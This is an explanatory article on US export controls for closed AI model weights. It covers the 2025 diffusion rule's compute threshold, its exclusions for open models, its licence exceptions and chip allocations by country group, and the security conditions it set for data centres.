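# Export controls on closed AI model weights: can they slow the spread of dangerous capabilities during a race?

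## What are closed model weights, and what would an export licence for them do?

Model weights are the learned numbers inside an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Together with the model's code, they let anyone with enough computing power run it. An export control on weights is a legal duty to obtain a government licence before sending them abroad or releasing them to a foreign national. The United States issued the first such control in January 2025 in the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or diffusion rule, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls. The control covered the most advanced closed models, meaning those whose developers keep the weights private. The government never enforced the diffusion rule, and BIS deleted the classification for model weights in November 2026, according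 to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster. Five months earlier, the Commerce Department had restricted foreign access to two closed models by a letter to their developer, Anthropic, so interest in controlling such models has outlasted the rule.

### Weights, training and compute

An AI model is a program that performs a long series of mathematical operations on a user's input. Its architecture is the arrangement of those operations, and its weights are numbers that determine how much each intermediate result affects the next. For example, a simple unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, where the values of w₁, w₂ and b are set by training. The large language models behind chatbots contain billions of such numbers or more.

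To train a model, the developer feeds large amounts of data through it while an optimisation algorithm evaluates the outputs and adjusts the weights, a little at a time, to improve later outputs. Before training, the outputs are meaningless. When a finished model runs, the weights stay fixed, and the computer passes each new input through the same operations to get an answer. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the computing that training took.

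Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The diffusion rule began to apply at 10^26 operations. A chip performing 10^15 operations a second without pause would need 10^11 seconds, or about 3,200 years, to complete a training run of that size. Ten thousand such chips would need about 116 days. The Bureau of Industry and Security similarly described such a run as requiring thousands of advanced chips working for several months or more.

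BIS used training compute as a proxy for capability. It argued that, for a given architecture, more compute goes with better performance, and that developers set a compute budget before they start training. The proxy is rough because, as BIS noted, developers of closed models had private algorithmic advances that got more capability from the same number of operations. BIS left room to adopt a better measure later.

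### Why a copied file differs from an account

Training a model's weights is slow and expensive, but the finished weights are a file that anyone who has it can quickly and cheaply copy and send on with ordinary computers. Using the weights also requires the model's architecture and supporting code, but these offer little protection because they are often public, or easier to reverse-engineer than new weights are to train.

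The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights private and sells access to the outputs. Customers usually reach the model through a chat application or an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the developer's servers and receive answers. If a model is open-weight, its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download.

A developer that offers a model through an interface can log requests, refuse some of them, close accounts and switch the model off. Anthropic disabled its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every customer after the Commerce Department's letter in June 2026, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor it or switch it off, and can train it further.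 They can also more easily remove the safeguards that developers add to stop a model from helping with, say, a biological weapon. But they still need the hardware to run the model, and their copy will fall behind as the developer builds newer ones.

### The case BIS made for control

In the background section of the diffusion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relied on two government assessments from 2024. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, judged that AI models could enable advanced military and intelligence applications, help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks and assist human rights abuses such as mass surveillance. The Department of Homeland Security concluded that AI might lower the barriers to weapons of mass destruction for states and other groups. BIS gave the example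 of a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences, which could provide protocols and troubleshooting advice to people who lacked the expertise to design and produce a weapon.

BIS then argued for licensing because of what could happen once weights leak. A terrorist organisation that obtained them could gain "permanent access to the full range of capabilities of that model", so a single diversion might do extreme harm. Because the file is easy to copy, it would also be hard to stop it from spreading further after one leak.

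The reasoning about copying is sound and few would dispute it, but the reasoning about danger was largely a forecast. BIS wrote that existing models below its threshold had shown "concerning capabilities", and that technical experts across the government agreed the next generation would significantly lower the barriers to harmful activities. Expert agreement is weaker evidence than a measured result, though a regulator that waits for measurements may be too late to stop the weights from spreading.

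BIS expected the control to delay the spread of these capabilities, not to prevent it permanently. It assumed that foreign sources would keep producing increasingly powerful models, and said the control would give officials and developers time to understand each generation of models and work on safeguards before the weights spread. The control's value therefore depends on how long it can delay that spread.

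### How a US export licence works

*The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson and Kerr, 2021) describes a system that rests on several statutes and covers defence articles, nuclear materials and dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. The main statute for dual-use items is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which BIS carries out through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Act directs BIS to restrict items that would add significantly to another country's military potential at the expense of US security, and to preserve American leadership in technology. These two aims can conflict when American companies want to sell a product worldwide.

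An exporter first asks whether an item is "subject to the EAR". According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, this category generally includes anything in the United States and anything of US origin, wherever it is. It also includes some goods that foreign companies make with US components, technology or equipment. The rules that cover goods made abroad with US technology or equipment are called foreign direct product rules.

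The exporter then looks for the item on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). BIS created ECCN 4E091 for the weights of the most advanced closed models. The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. Whether the exporter needs a licence depends on the classification, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. Many transactions don't need one, and licence exceptions exempt others. If a licence is needed, the exporter applies to BIS, which can refuse, approve, or approve with conditions such as security measures at the receiving site.

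Four kinds of act can call for a licence:

- An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States, as when a developer uploads its weights to a data centre in Norway.
- A reexport sends the item from one foreign country to another, say from Norway to Brazil.
- A transfer within a country changes the end user or end use there, as when the Norwegian data centre hands the weights to a different company in Oslo.
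- A deemed export happens inside the United States, when someone releases technology or source code to a foreign national. It counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

In effect, an export licence governs who can use the file more than where an encrypted copy travels. Sending or storing unclassified technology abroad is not an export if end-to-end encryption of a set standard protects it, no third party receives the means to decrypt it, and nobody deliberately stores it in a country under a US arms embargo. But a person who passes on a password or other access information, knowing that this will release the technology, needs the same authorisation as for exporting the technology itself.

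Using a model over a network does not fit these categories well. Reddie (2026) observes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the weights of leading American models stay in the United States while cloud services offer their capabilities all over the world. BIS's diffusion rule placed no new restrictions on API access. In older guidance on cloud computing, BIS reasoned similarly that a company renting out computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). The June 2026 letter to Anthropic nevertheless treated access to a model as an export, a position that Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* describes as novel.

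### Why published weights fall outside

With few exceptions, published information is not subject to the EAR. Technology or software counts as published once someone makes it available to the public without restricting further distribution, and posting it on an open website is enough. This makes practical sense because licensing lets officials examine a recipient, and a file that anyone may download has no particular recipient. A related exclusion covers the results of fundamental research that scientists intend to publish.

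Under the diffusion rule, a developer would have needed a licence to send a covered file of model weights privately to one company in India, but not to put the same file on a public website. The Bureau of Industry and Security accepted this difference deliberately. In January 2025 it judged that the best open-weight models were less powerful than the best closed ones, and that for the time being the benefits of open release outweighed the risks. It gave the examples of small research groups that study model safety and small firms that build translation tools. It also said the government would keep watching for heightened risks.

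BIS can narrow the exclusion. Some published encryption software remains subject to the EAR, and so do files posted online that are ready to feed into a machine tool or 3D printer to make a gun.

### Competition, and the five ways out

In its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the Bureau of Industry and Security named the "unchecked proliferation" of the most advanced models as one of the risks it wanted to reduce. Race-driven proliferation is a narrower term for the spread of misuse-relevant capabilities that competition causes through early release, imitation and theft.

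Suppose one company trains a model that finds and exploits software flaws better than most specialists can. Its rivals lose customers until they have an equivalent, so they release their own models early, with less time for testing and safeguards. Companies further behind imitate the leader by reproducing its methods or training on its outputs. A state or company that can't catch up this way has a motive to steal the model. Each step spreads the capability to more holders, which raises the chance that one of them will be careless or hostile. As the leader's advantage shrinks, it has more reason to hurry its next release. These incentives don't make any of the steps certain. A rival may decide, for instance, that a careless release would hurt it more than a late one.

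A capability can leave its developer by five routes. A licence requirement for closed weights affects them very unequally.

| Route | What happens | Does the licence reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful transfer of weights | The developer sends the file to a customer, a partner or its own data centre abroad | Yes, directly |
| Open release | The developer publishes the weights | No; published weights are outside the EAR |
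| Distillation | A rival trains its own model on the answers of the developer's model | No; the developer's weights never move |
| Theft | An intruder or insider copies the file | Only indirectly, through security conditions on licensed sites |
| Independent development | A rival trains a comparable model from scratch | It does not stop the training, though a foreign direct product rule can cover later transfers of the resulting weights |

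An export licence directly controls only lawful transfers, and there were probably few of these to begin with, since BIS judged that developers hold their most advanced closed weights closely. Many of the transfers that matter may be within a single company, because BIS noted that American developers may need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well. Each foreign site is another place from which someone could steal the weights. Licensing can reduce this risk by letting BIS decide which countries may host copies and how those copies must be protected, but it does not prevent theft from servers in the United States.

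A licence for weights cannot prevent independent development alone; it must be combined with controls on hardware. BIS reasoned that hostile states and groups would need thousands of advanced chips to train comparable weights of their own, and it limited both chips and weights in the same rule.

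## Which models did the January 2025 rule cover?

The diffusion rule controlled weights through a single entry on the Commerce Control List, ECCN 4E091. Its heading covers the "parameters" of any AI model that took 10^26 or more "operations" to train. In notes beneath the heading, the Bureau of Industry and Security set out definitions and exclusions that could exempt a model well above 10^26 or cover one whose own training fell well below it. The exact wording matters because law firms summarised these notes differently, and one summary gave different numbers.

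### What counted towards 10^26

The entry used "parameters" to mean a model's weights, excluding its architecture and supporting code. "Operations" meant the arithmetic of pre-training (the long first run on a large body of data) and of all later training, including fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to particular tasks. Collecting and cleaning the data did not count.

BIS gave a worked example for a very simple network. For each piece of training data, the computer runs the network forwards to get an output, then backwards to work out how each weight should change. If the network has N weights, the forward pass takes N multiplications and N additions, or 2N operations, and the backward pass takes 4N. Training on D pieces of data therefore takes:

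operations = 6 × N × D

The same formula is a common way to estimate training operations for large language models, which learn from tokens, or short pieces of text. Suppose a model has 400 billion weights and trains on 40 trillion tokens. Training takes 6 × (4×10^11) × (4×10^13) = 9.6×10^25 operations, just below the threshold. If the developer later fine-tunes the model on another 2 trillion tokens, that adds 4.8×10^24 operations and brings the total to about 1.01×10^26, so the control covers the fine-tuned version but not the original.

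BIS also closed off one way to keep the count low. A developer could put most of its computing into one model, use it to generate training data, and then train a second model on that data using far less computing. Under the notes to the entry, if more than ten per cent of the second model's training operations used unpublished data from a single generating model, the developer had to add the operations used to produce the data. If the generating model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train that model too.

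For example, suppose model A took 9×10^25 operations to train and its developer keeps it private. A uses 10^24 operations to generate training data for model B, which trains for 2×10^25 operations, half of them on A's data. B's total under the rule is 2×10^25 + 10^24 + 9×10^25, or 1.11×10^26, so the rule covers B even though its own training used only a fifth of the threshold. If the developer had published A's weights, B's total would have been 2.1×10^25, far below the threshold. If several closed models generated the data, the developer added only the largest model's training total and counted no training operation twice.

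This clause applied only to a later export of B's weights, and distillation itself stayed out of the rule's reach.

### A threshold that rose with open models

The rule did not cover published weights, as with other published technology. BIS also exempted some closed models, reasoning that nobody has a motive to steal a closed model if a stronger one is free to download. Nextgov's *Commerce announces new export control on US AI products* (2025) includes a remark that the threshold for closed models "will move up automatically".

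Note 2 to the entry excluded any closed model trained with fewer operations than someone using the most efficient published training methods would need to train a model as capable as the most advanced published one. This number of operations can be called the matching figure. Capability was measured on "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks", that is, on a combination of standard tests.

The rule at first covers a closed model trained with 3×10^26 operations. If another developer then publishes the weights of a stronger model trained with 5×10^26, the closed model may no longer be controlled, depending on how efficiently the open model was trained. If the best published methods would need 4×10^26 operations to match the open model, the closed model falls below that threshold and is no longer controlled. If they would need only 2.5×10^26, because the open model's developer used far more computing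 than necessary, the closed model stays controlled.

BIS added that the matching figure should not fall as algorithms improve. This gave companies some certainty, since a model that had left the control would not come back under it when someone found a more efficient way to train. But it also meant that the exclusion compared amounts of training compute, and a closed model could be more capable than its compute suggested. Suppose the matching figure stands at 4×10^26 operations and training methods become three times as efficient over the next year. A closed developer who then uses 3.9×10^26 operations gets a model that would have needed about 1.2×10^27 a year earlier. That model is well ahead of anything published but still outside the control.

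The opposite error was also possible, because under Note 2 a closed model weaker than the best open model would still have needed to comply if it had used more operations than the matching figure. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the rule, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), instead described the exclusion as covering closed models "less powerful" than the best open one, even above 10^26 operations.

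The rise was also not quite automatic, because someone had to work out the matching figure. A developer could classify its own model using guidance from BIS, or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute (a government body that tested advanced models) and the Department of Energy, if they had published any. Otherwise it could ask BIS for a classification. The entry did not name the benchmarks or explain how to combine them. *The Parting Blow*, a client note from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, suggested that exporters might find self-classification difficult.

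*The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the exemptions made ECCN 4E091 "largely symbolic". That is an overstatement while the strongest closed models are ahead of the open ones, because the control was meant to reach those closed models. The description would be fair if open models caught up, and BIS designed the entry to stop applying in that case.

### Closed models built on open ones

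Many companies download an open-weight model, train it further on their own data and keep the result private. The operations spent on the original counted towards the new model's total, so even light fine-tuning could have produced a controlled item. BIS therefore left such derivatives outside the entry unless the additional training exceeded the higher of 2.5×10^25 operations and 25 per cent of the matching figure. The flat allowance applied while the matching figure was below 10^26. Above that, the percentage applied, so the allowance grew with the best open model.

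Summaries of the rule disagree about the allowance. A note on Mondaq gives it as 10^25 operations or 10 per cent of the training operations. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* has the right numbers but calculates the 25 per cent from the total training operations. ArentFox Schiff's summary is the closest. It calculates the percentage from the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model, whereas the rule refers to the operations *needed* to match that model. Even BIS's preamble gives the flat allowance as 2×10^25 operations, while the entry itself gives 2.5×10^25.

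Mondaq's lower figures may come from an earlier draft. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put a version of the rule online before official publication and warned on its *Advanced Compute Resources* page that the Federal Register text would take precedence if the two differed.

These differences would have changed whether the rule covered real companies' models. In a hypothetical case, the most advanced open-weight model available took 1.5×10^26 operations to train and could not have been trained with fewer using published methods, so its matching figure is also 1.5×10^26. Three companies each build a closed model on it, with different amounts of further training.

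| Reading of the allowance | Most further training allowed | 1.2×10^25 more | 3×10^25 more | 4×10^25 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published entry: 25% of the matching figure | 3.75×10^25 | Outside | Outside | Covered |
| Mondaq: 10%, taken from the open model's training | 1.5×10^25 | Outside | Covered | Covered |
| Perkins Coie: 25% of the total, including the further training | 5×10^25 | Outside | Outside | Outside |

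The published entry could also give a different result for the same open model. If better methods would have matched it with 8×10^25 operations, 25 per cent of that would be only 2×10^25, so the flat allowance of 2.5×10^25 would apply. The company that added 3×10^25 would then have a covered model, which it could not have learned from the open model's training total alone.

The rule, as reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), contained a separate 25 per cent limit, which may have added to the confusion. Data centres with a special BIS authorisation could fine-tune a covered model in places where they could not train one from scratch, provided the fine-tuning used no more than 25 per cent of that model's own training operations. This limit did not affect whether a model was covered.

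### Which models were in range in January 2025

The rule probably covered no models that existed at the time. According to Mondaq, BIS acknowledged that it did not believe any existing model met the test. The published explanation of the weights control supports this less directly. BIS wrote that no open-weight model was known to have been trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it called models at that level "the next generation". It also said that a control on weights below the threshold would not work, because they were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar models. Perkins Coie estimated that 10^26 operations was roughly double the amount used to train the most advanced models of the time and concluded that the rule would not affect existing ones.

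A factor of two is a small margin because, as BIS observed, leading developers were increasing the scale of their training by "several multiples each year". If the largest models stood at 5×10^25 operations and training compute grew, say, fourfold a year, the largest models would reach 10^26 in about six months and 8×10^26 after two years. BIS was therefore writing a rule for models that developers were planning or already training. At that growth rate, 10^26 would soon no longer distinguish the few most advanced systems, unless open releases raised the threshold.

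The entry also covered some models developed abroad. Under a new foreign direct product rule, weights above the threshold came under US jurisdiction if the developer produced them with advanced chips or servers subject to the EAR. BIS adapted a provision written for factories, treating the chips and servers as "major components" of a plant and the trained weights as the plant's product. A French company that trained a closed model with 2×10^26 operations on such chips would have held a US-controlled item, whether or not it needed a licence to transfer the weights.

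According to a note in AGORA's copy of the rule, foreign-made weights remained covered after fine-tuning or quantization (storing the weights less precisely to shrink the model). The rule would not have applied to a company that did all its training on hardware outside US jurisdiction. BIS thought this unlikely, because training on that scale required advanced chips, and it had found many foreign developers using chips made directly with US technology.

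### How well training compute tracks danger

The number of operations used to train a model doesn't measure what the model has learned. The chemical and biological model that BIS used to illustrate the danger would not have been covered if it took 10^24 operations to train, however useful it was to someone designing a weapon. A closed model that took 2×10^26 operations would have been covered even if it was good only at translation. The threshold makes sense for general-purpose models, whose abilities in chemistry, programming and persuasion tend to improve together as training grows, but much less sense for narrow ones.

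Even for general-purpose models, the computing needed for a given level of performance falls each year as developers find better architectures, data and training methods. If it falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that needs C operations today will need C/g^t after t years. Older estimates put g at about 3. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts it at about 6, with wide uncertainty.

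The threshold would stop covering a capability sooner under the higher estimate. A capability that needed 10^26 operations in January 2025 would need about 1.1×10^25 two years later if g is 3, and about 2.8×10^24 if g is 6. A capability that first appeared in a model trained with 10^27 operations, ten times the threshold, would fall below the threshold after about 25 months at the slower rate and 15 months at the faster one. These figures are averages over many tests, so the computing needed for one particular dangerous ability, such as planning an attack on a power grid, might fall faster or more slowly.

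*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma 2026) sets out an economic framework for the same process. After a leading developer shows that a capability is possible, the cost of reproducing it usually falls as chips and training methods improve and know-how spreads, so more actors find it worth acquiring. Better algorithms undermine a compute threshold directly, because they let developers train a dangerous model with fewer operations than the threshold. Cheaper hardware doesn't change the number of operations needed, but it lets more people afford them. A licensing office that tracked only the operation count would miss both changes.

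The count also left out computing at run time. Some models now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and they can solve harder problems when they write more. The rule counts two operations per weight for a forward pass, so a model with 400 billion weights uses about 8×10^11 operations on each token. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes 8×10^14 operations, and one of 100,000 tokens takes 8×10^16. It would take more than a billion of the longer answers to use as many operations as one training run at the threshold. So the same weights can be more or less dangerous depending on how much computing their holder uses to run them.

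The rule covered part of this. Developers teach models to reason largely through further training, in which the model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. That training counted towards the total. The operations spent producing the attempts would arguably have counted too, once training on them passed the ten per cent mark, because the attempts are data that a version of the same model generated.

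### The defence of a compute threshold

The best argument for counting operations is that a developer can estimate the number before training begins, because it has to budget for the chips and the time. Nobody can test a model for dangerous capabilities until it exists, and by then someone could steal its weights. Test results also depend on the skill of the testers, who may miss an ability that a determined user would later bring out with better instructions or further training.

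A count of operations is also harder to dispute than a judgement of danger. Most developers could see that they were nowhere near 10^26 and ignore the control. A cloud company could estimate from the number of chips and hours whether a customer's run was nearing the threshold, without inspecting the model. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave up part of this advantage when it tied the exclusion for closed models to benchmark scores. A developer could calculate whether it had crossed 10^26, but it then needed a contestable comparison of capabilities to learn whether the exclusion applied.

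BIS was trying to control models that few others could produce, which weakens the objection that the computing needed for a given capability declines over time. To keep the threshold at the same level of capability, BIS would have had to lower it to about 3.3×10^25 operations after one year and 1.1×10^25 after two, even at the slower rate of improvement. Each reduction would have brought in more developers in more countries, and BIS had already concluded that controlling models available from foreign sources would be ineffective. Once a capability needs only a tenth of the computing it once did, requiring a licence for one company's weights does much less to keep that capability scarce.

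That argument supports using the threshold to pick out the newest and largest general-purpose models for a while, but it doesn't show that the operation count measures danger. A regulator could have used the count only to choose which models to test before deciding which to control.

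## Where could covered weights go, and how were they tied to chips?

An American developer that copies model weights covered by ECCN 4E091 to a data centre abroad is exporting them. Under the diffusion rule, every such export needed a licence or a licence exception, whatever the destination. Companies from the United States and its close allies could receive the weights under a broad exception if they secured the site where the weights were stored. For most other companies, the rule came close to a ban on receiving them. The rule also limited how many advanced chips most countries could import, which affected where developers could run their models and who could train comparable ones.

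### A licence for every destination

The Bureau of Industry and Security required a licence to send covered weights to any country because it expected hostile buyers to work through third countries. Chinese companies had already used foreign subsidiaries in uncontrolled places to buy restricted chips, and a file is much easier to pass on than hardware. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) notes that restricting everyone first and then granting exemptions also gave BIS leverage over data-centre operators, who had to track and report their chips and weights to qualify.

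BIS gave three different accounts of when it would apply a presumption of denial, so summaries of the rule could easily disagree. Under this presumption, BIS refuses a licence unless the applicant makes a strong case for it. One passage of the preamble applied the presumption to every application for covered weights. A later passage applied it only to destinations outside a list of allies, with a presumption of approval for the allies. The regulation itself, in § 742.6(b)(14), applied the presumption of denial to end users whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, were outside the listed countries.

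| Where BIS stated the policy | British company in London | Brazilian company's London office | US company's own site in Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preamble, first passage | Denial | Denial | Denial |
| Preamble, second passage | Approval | Approval | Denial |
| Regulation | No presumption stated | Denial | No presumption stated |

The regulation has legal force and the preamble only explains it, so the presumption of denial depended on the home country of the company receiving the weights, not on the location of the data centre. The regulation gave no one a presumption of approval for weights. This mattered little for the British company, which could normally have used a licence exception without applying for a licence. The American company in Beijing would have needed a licence, which BIS could still have refused.

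### The exception for companies from listed countries

License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA) was the only license exception available for covered weights. It was open to companies headquartered in the United States, Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan or the United Kingdom. BIS said it chose places where the government had taken steps to prevent diversion and where companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served shared security interests.

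A company from a listed country could receive covered weights almost anywhere, including in countries not on the list. The exception did not cover Macau or countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. Eligibility also depended on the home country of a company's ultimate parent, so an Indian company could not qualify by opening an office in Dublin.

The company had to store the weights in a facility that met three sets of security requirements, covering the building, the computers and the staff. Read literally, the regulation imposed these in London as well as in Mumbai. Companies had to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025, but BIS delayed these requirements until 15 January 2026. If the rule had survived, developers could have used the exception for eight months before the security requirements took effect.

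### Foreign employees

American AI companies employ many foreign nationals. Without an exemption from the rules on deemed exports, a developer might have needed a licence for each foreign researcher who worked with a covered model's weights.

BIS exempted "permanent regular employees" of companies from the United States and the other listed countries. A Chinese citizen with a permanent job at a laboratory in San Francisco could therefore have worked with the weights without a licence under this control. The exemption did not cover visiting academics who were not employees. A separate anti-terrorism control on the same weights still applied to Iran, Syria and North Korea.

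An employee who took a copy of the file home to China would still have needed an export licence. Under the exemption, BIS relied on companies' own security to stop employees from taking copies without one. That made sense if BIS wanted American companies to keep hiring from abroad, but insiders are one of the likelier routes for theft.

### Weights trained outside the United States

When the foreign direct product rule brought a model trained abroad under US jurisdiction, the restrictions on transferring its weights depended on the recipient's home country. A French company could have used the AIA exception to copy its own weights to its data centre in Brazil. A company from the United Arab Emirates, which was not a listed country, could have used the same exception to send its weights to a French company if the French company's site met the security requirements. It would have needed a licence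 to send them to another Emirati company, even one in the same city, and its application would have faced the presumption of denial.

The Emirati company would not have needed a licence to keep the weights where it had trained them and sell access to the outputs. To keep such companies from training covered models, BIS relied on limiting the supply of chips.

The provision also cited § 742.6(b)(10), the paragraph on chips, for the review policy. This looks like a drafting error, because the preamble makes clear that BIS meant to treat foreign-made weights like any others under ECCN 4E091.

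### A warning sign for cloud companies

A foreign company might also have avoided importing chips by renting them in the United States. It could set up an American subsidiary, pay a cloud company for a training run in Virginia, and collect the weights there. Giving the weights to the subsidiary might not be an export, but sending them to the parent would be.

BIS responded by adding red flag 28 to the list of warning signs, or "red flags", in its guidance to exporters. It applied when a cloud company was going to help train a covered model for a customer whose headquarters or ultimate parent was outside the listed countries. The cloud company was to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. If so, the company had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. BIS warned that a cloud company might have aided and abetted a violation if it went ahead without a licence.

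This guidance did not prohibit the training run. It depended on the cloud company knowing roughly how large the run was and who owned the customer, and on the customer answering truthfully. But the guidance made it harder for a cloud company to claim afterwards that it hadn't known.

### Three groups of countries

The chip controls divided the world into three groups. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes their logic as strict controls on arms-embargoed countries, looser ones on a broad middle group, and few or none on an inner ring of allies. Commentators often call the inner ring Tier 1 and the middle group Tier 2. Rhodium Group describes the middle group as running from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia.

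BIS measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Lynskey's *NVIDIA GPU Architectures Series* says the H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia released in 2022, performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 16,000. The control covered chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and denser chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more. The Institute for Progress puts the H100 at almost ten times the export threshold, which is consistent with the 1,600 figure.

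BIS left its strict rules for China and the rest of the embargoed group unchanged. Companies from listed countries could import any number of chips into those countries under the AIA exception after certifying once that they would not pass the chips on or rent them to outsiders for training covered models. If a company's total reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, it also had to send the certification to BIS.

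Buyers in the middle group had several routes, with very different limits.

| Route | What the limit applied to | Limit in TPP | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception | One company, each calendar year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences | A whole country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,000 |
| Ordinary licences, with government assurances | A whole country, 2025 to 2027 | Up to 1.58 billion | 99,000 |
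| National validated end user, early 2025 | One company in one country | 633 million | 40,000 |
| National validated end user, end of 2025 | One company in one country | 1.58 billion | 99,000 |
| National validated end user, end of 2026 | One company in one country | 4.27 billion | 267,000 |
| National validated end user, 2027 | One company in one country | 5.06 billion | 317,000 |

The small-order exception was for universities, hospitals and businesses that wanted some computing power but were not building a frontier model. The seller had to ship directly to the buyer, obtain a certificate that the buyer was within its annual limit, and notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s. Small orders did not use up a country's allocation, because BIS counted only licensed chips against it.

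Larger orders needed a licence. BIS would presume approval until the country had reached its allocation, then refuse further applications. The allocation covered all three years, so early buyers could have used it up in the first. A government could get up to double the allocation by giving Washington assurances about protecting the chips, but BIS had not named any qualifying countries when it published the rule.

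Bureau of Industry and Security officials expected these limits to allow any model "short of the frontier". At 16-bit precision, which is common in training, an H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second. By a rough calculation, 1,700 of them running at full speed would need almost two years to reach 10^26 operations. If one company could gather a country's entire allocation of 49,000, it would need about 24 days. Real training runs are well below full speed, but even at a third of it the company would finish in about ten weeks.

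So the national allocation alone would not have stopped a country from training a model above the threshold. BIS could refuse particular orders or attach conditions to licences, and the foreign direct product rule would have covered the resulting weights. BIS also expected that by 2027 the most advanced models would need much larger clusters, so a model trained with 10^26 operations might no longer have been near the frontier.

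### Validated data centres

A company that wanted more chips in a middle-group country could apply to become a validated end user. It would accept security and reporting conditions in advance, and could then receive chips without an individual licence for each shipment. BIS had opened this scheme to data centres in October 2024, and the diffusion rule split it in two.

National validation was open to companies from any country outside the embargoed group, but an applicant needed separate approval for each country where it wanted to build. BIS set the rising limits in the table so that each company's computing capacity would stay about twelve months, or one generation, behind the cluster needed to train the most advanced models. Chips held under these limits did not count towards the host country's allocation. By 2027, one validated company could have held more than six times as many chips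 as all the ordinary licensees in the host country combined.

Universal validation was for companies from the listed countries. One approval let them build anywhere outside the embargoed group, subject to limits on how they distributed their total computing power:

- no more than 25 per cent outside the listed countries
- no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside the list
- for American companies, no more than 50 per cent outside the United States

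A US cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s, or 16 billion TPP, would have had to keep at least 500,000 at home. It could have placed up to 250,000 across the middle group (4 billion TPP), with no more than 70,000 in India (1.12 billion TPP). Because these limits rose as the company grew, building more at home would have allowed it to build more abroad.

In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Heim (2025) argues that the framework used computing power as leverage to shape how AI spread. He says it also positioned Tier 1 computing providers to lead globally. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, similarly thought the rule arguably made it easier for Microsoft, Google and Amazon to deploy chips overseas.

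The rule's text supports this on procedure, since a universal approval applied in most of the world and a national one in a single country. The advantage in chip numbers is less clear. In early 2025, the American company with a million H100s could have placed 7 per cent of them, or 70,000, in India, while a nationally validated Indian rival was limited to 40,000. By the end of that year, the rival's limit would have risen to 99,000. The American company would have needed about 4.5 million H100s in total for its 7 per cent to match the rival's 2027 limit.

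### What a data centre had to do

Validated companies had to meet all the conditions, and the three parts on buildings, computers and staff also applied to covered weights held under the AIA exception without validation. For example, the server area could have no windows, and guards had to patrol around the clock unless the site had an intrusion alarm with a fifteen-minute response. An accredited outside assessor also had to certify each year that the data centre met a US government security standard for sensitive systems.

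Covered weights had to be kept on dedicated machines that no other organisation used. The operator also had to limit how much data could leave through each connection to those machines. If the permitted rate was high enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the connection could offer only a narrow interface for defined tasks, such as answering users' questions.

A model with 400 billion weights, stored in two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes. Six months is about 1.6 × 10^7 seconds, so a connection would reach the limit at about 50 kilobytes a second. That is enough for roughly 12,500 tokens of text a second, or 250 users who each receive 50 tokens a second. Any popular service would exceed the limit and have to use the narrow interface. The requirement seems sensible, because such an interface returns answers and gives no direct way to read the file.

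The operator had to vet staff with unescorted access and exclude anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an embargoed country. If someone had worked for a private Chinese company, that required further checks but did not automatically disqualify them. Validated companies also had to remove advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment from their supply chains, report their chip holdings twice a year and watch for uses that violated human rights.

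The conditions ended with an exemption for intentional publication, so a company could have spent heavily on guarding a file and then lawfully posted it online. The exemption followed from BIS's decision not to control published weights, but it meant the security requirements protected weights only as long as their owners wanted to keep them secret. BIS also accepted that some risk of theft remained even at a validated site in an allied country.

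### Why BIS put chips and weights in one rule

Each control closed a gap in the other. Limits on chips made it harder for a company that could not obtain an American model to train its own. Without the licence requirement for weights, a developer could have sent the weights of a model trained on a large American cluster to a buyer who was not allowed to build such a cluster.

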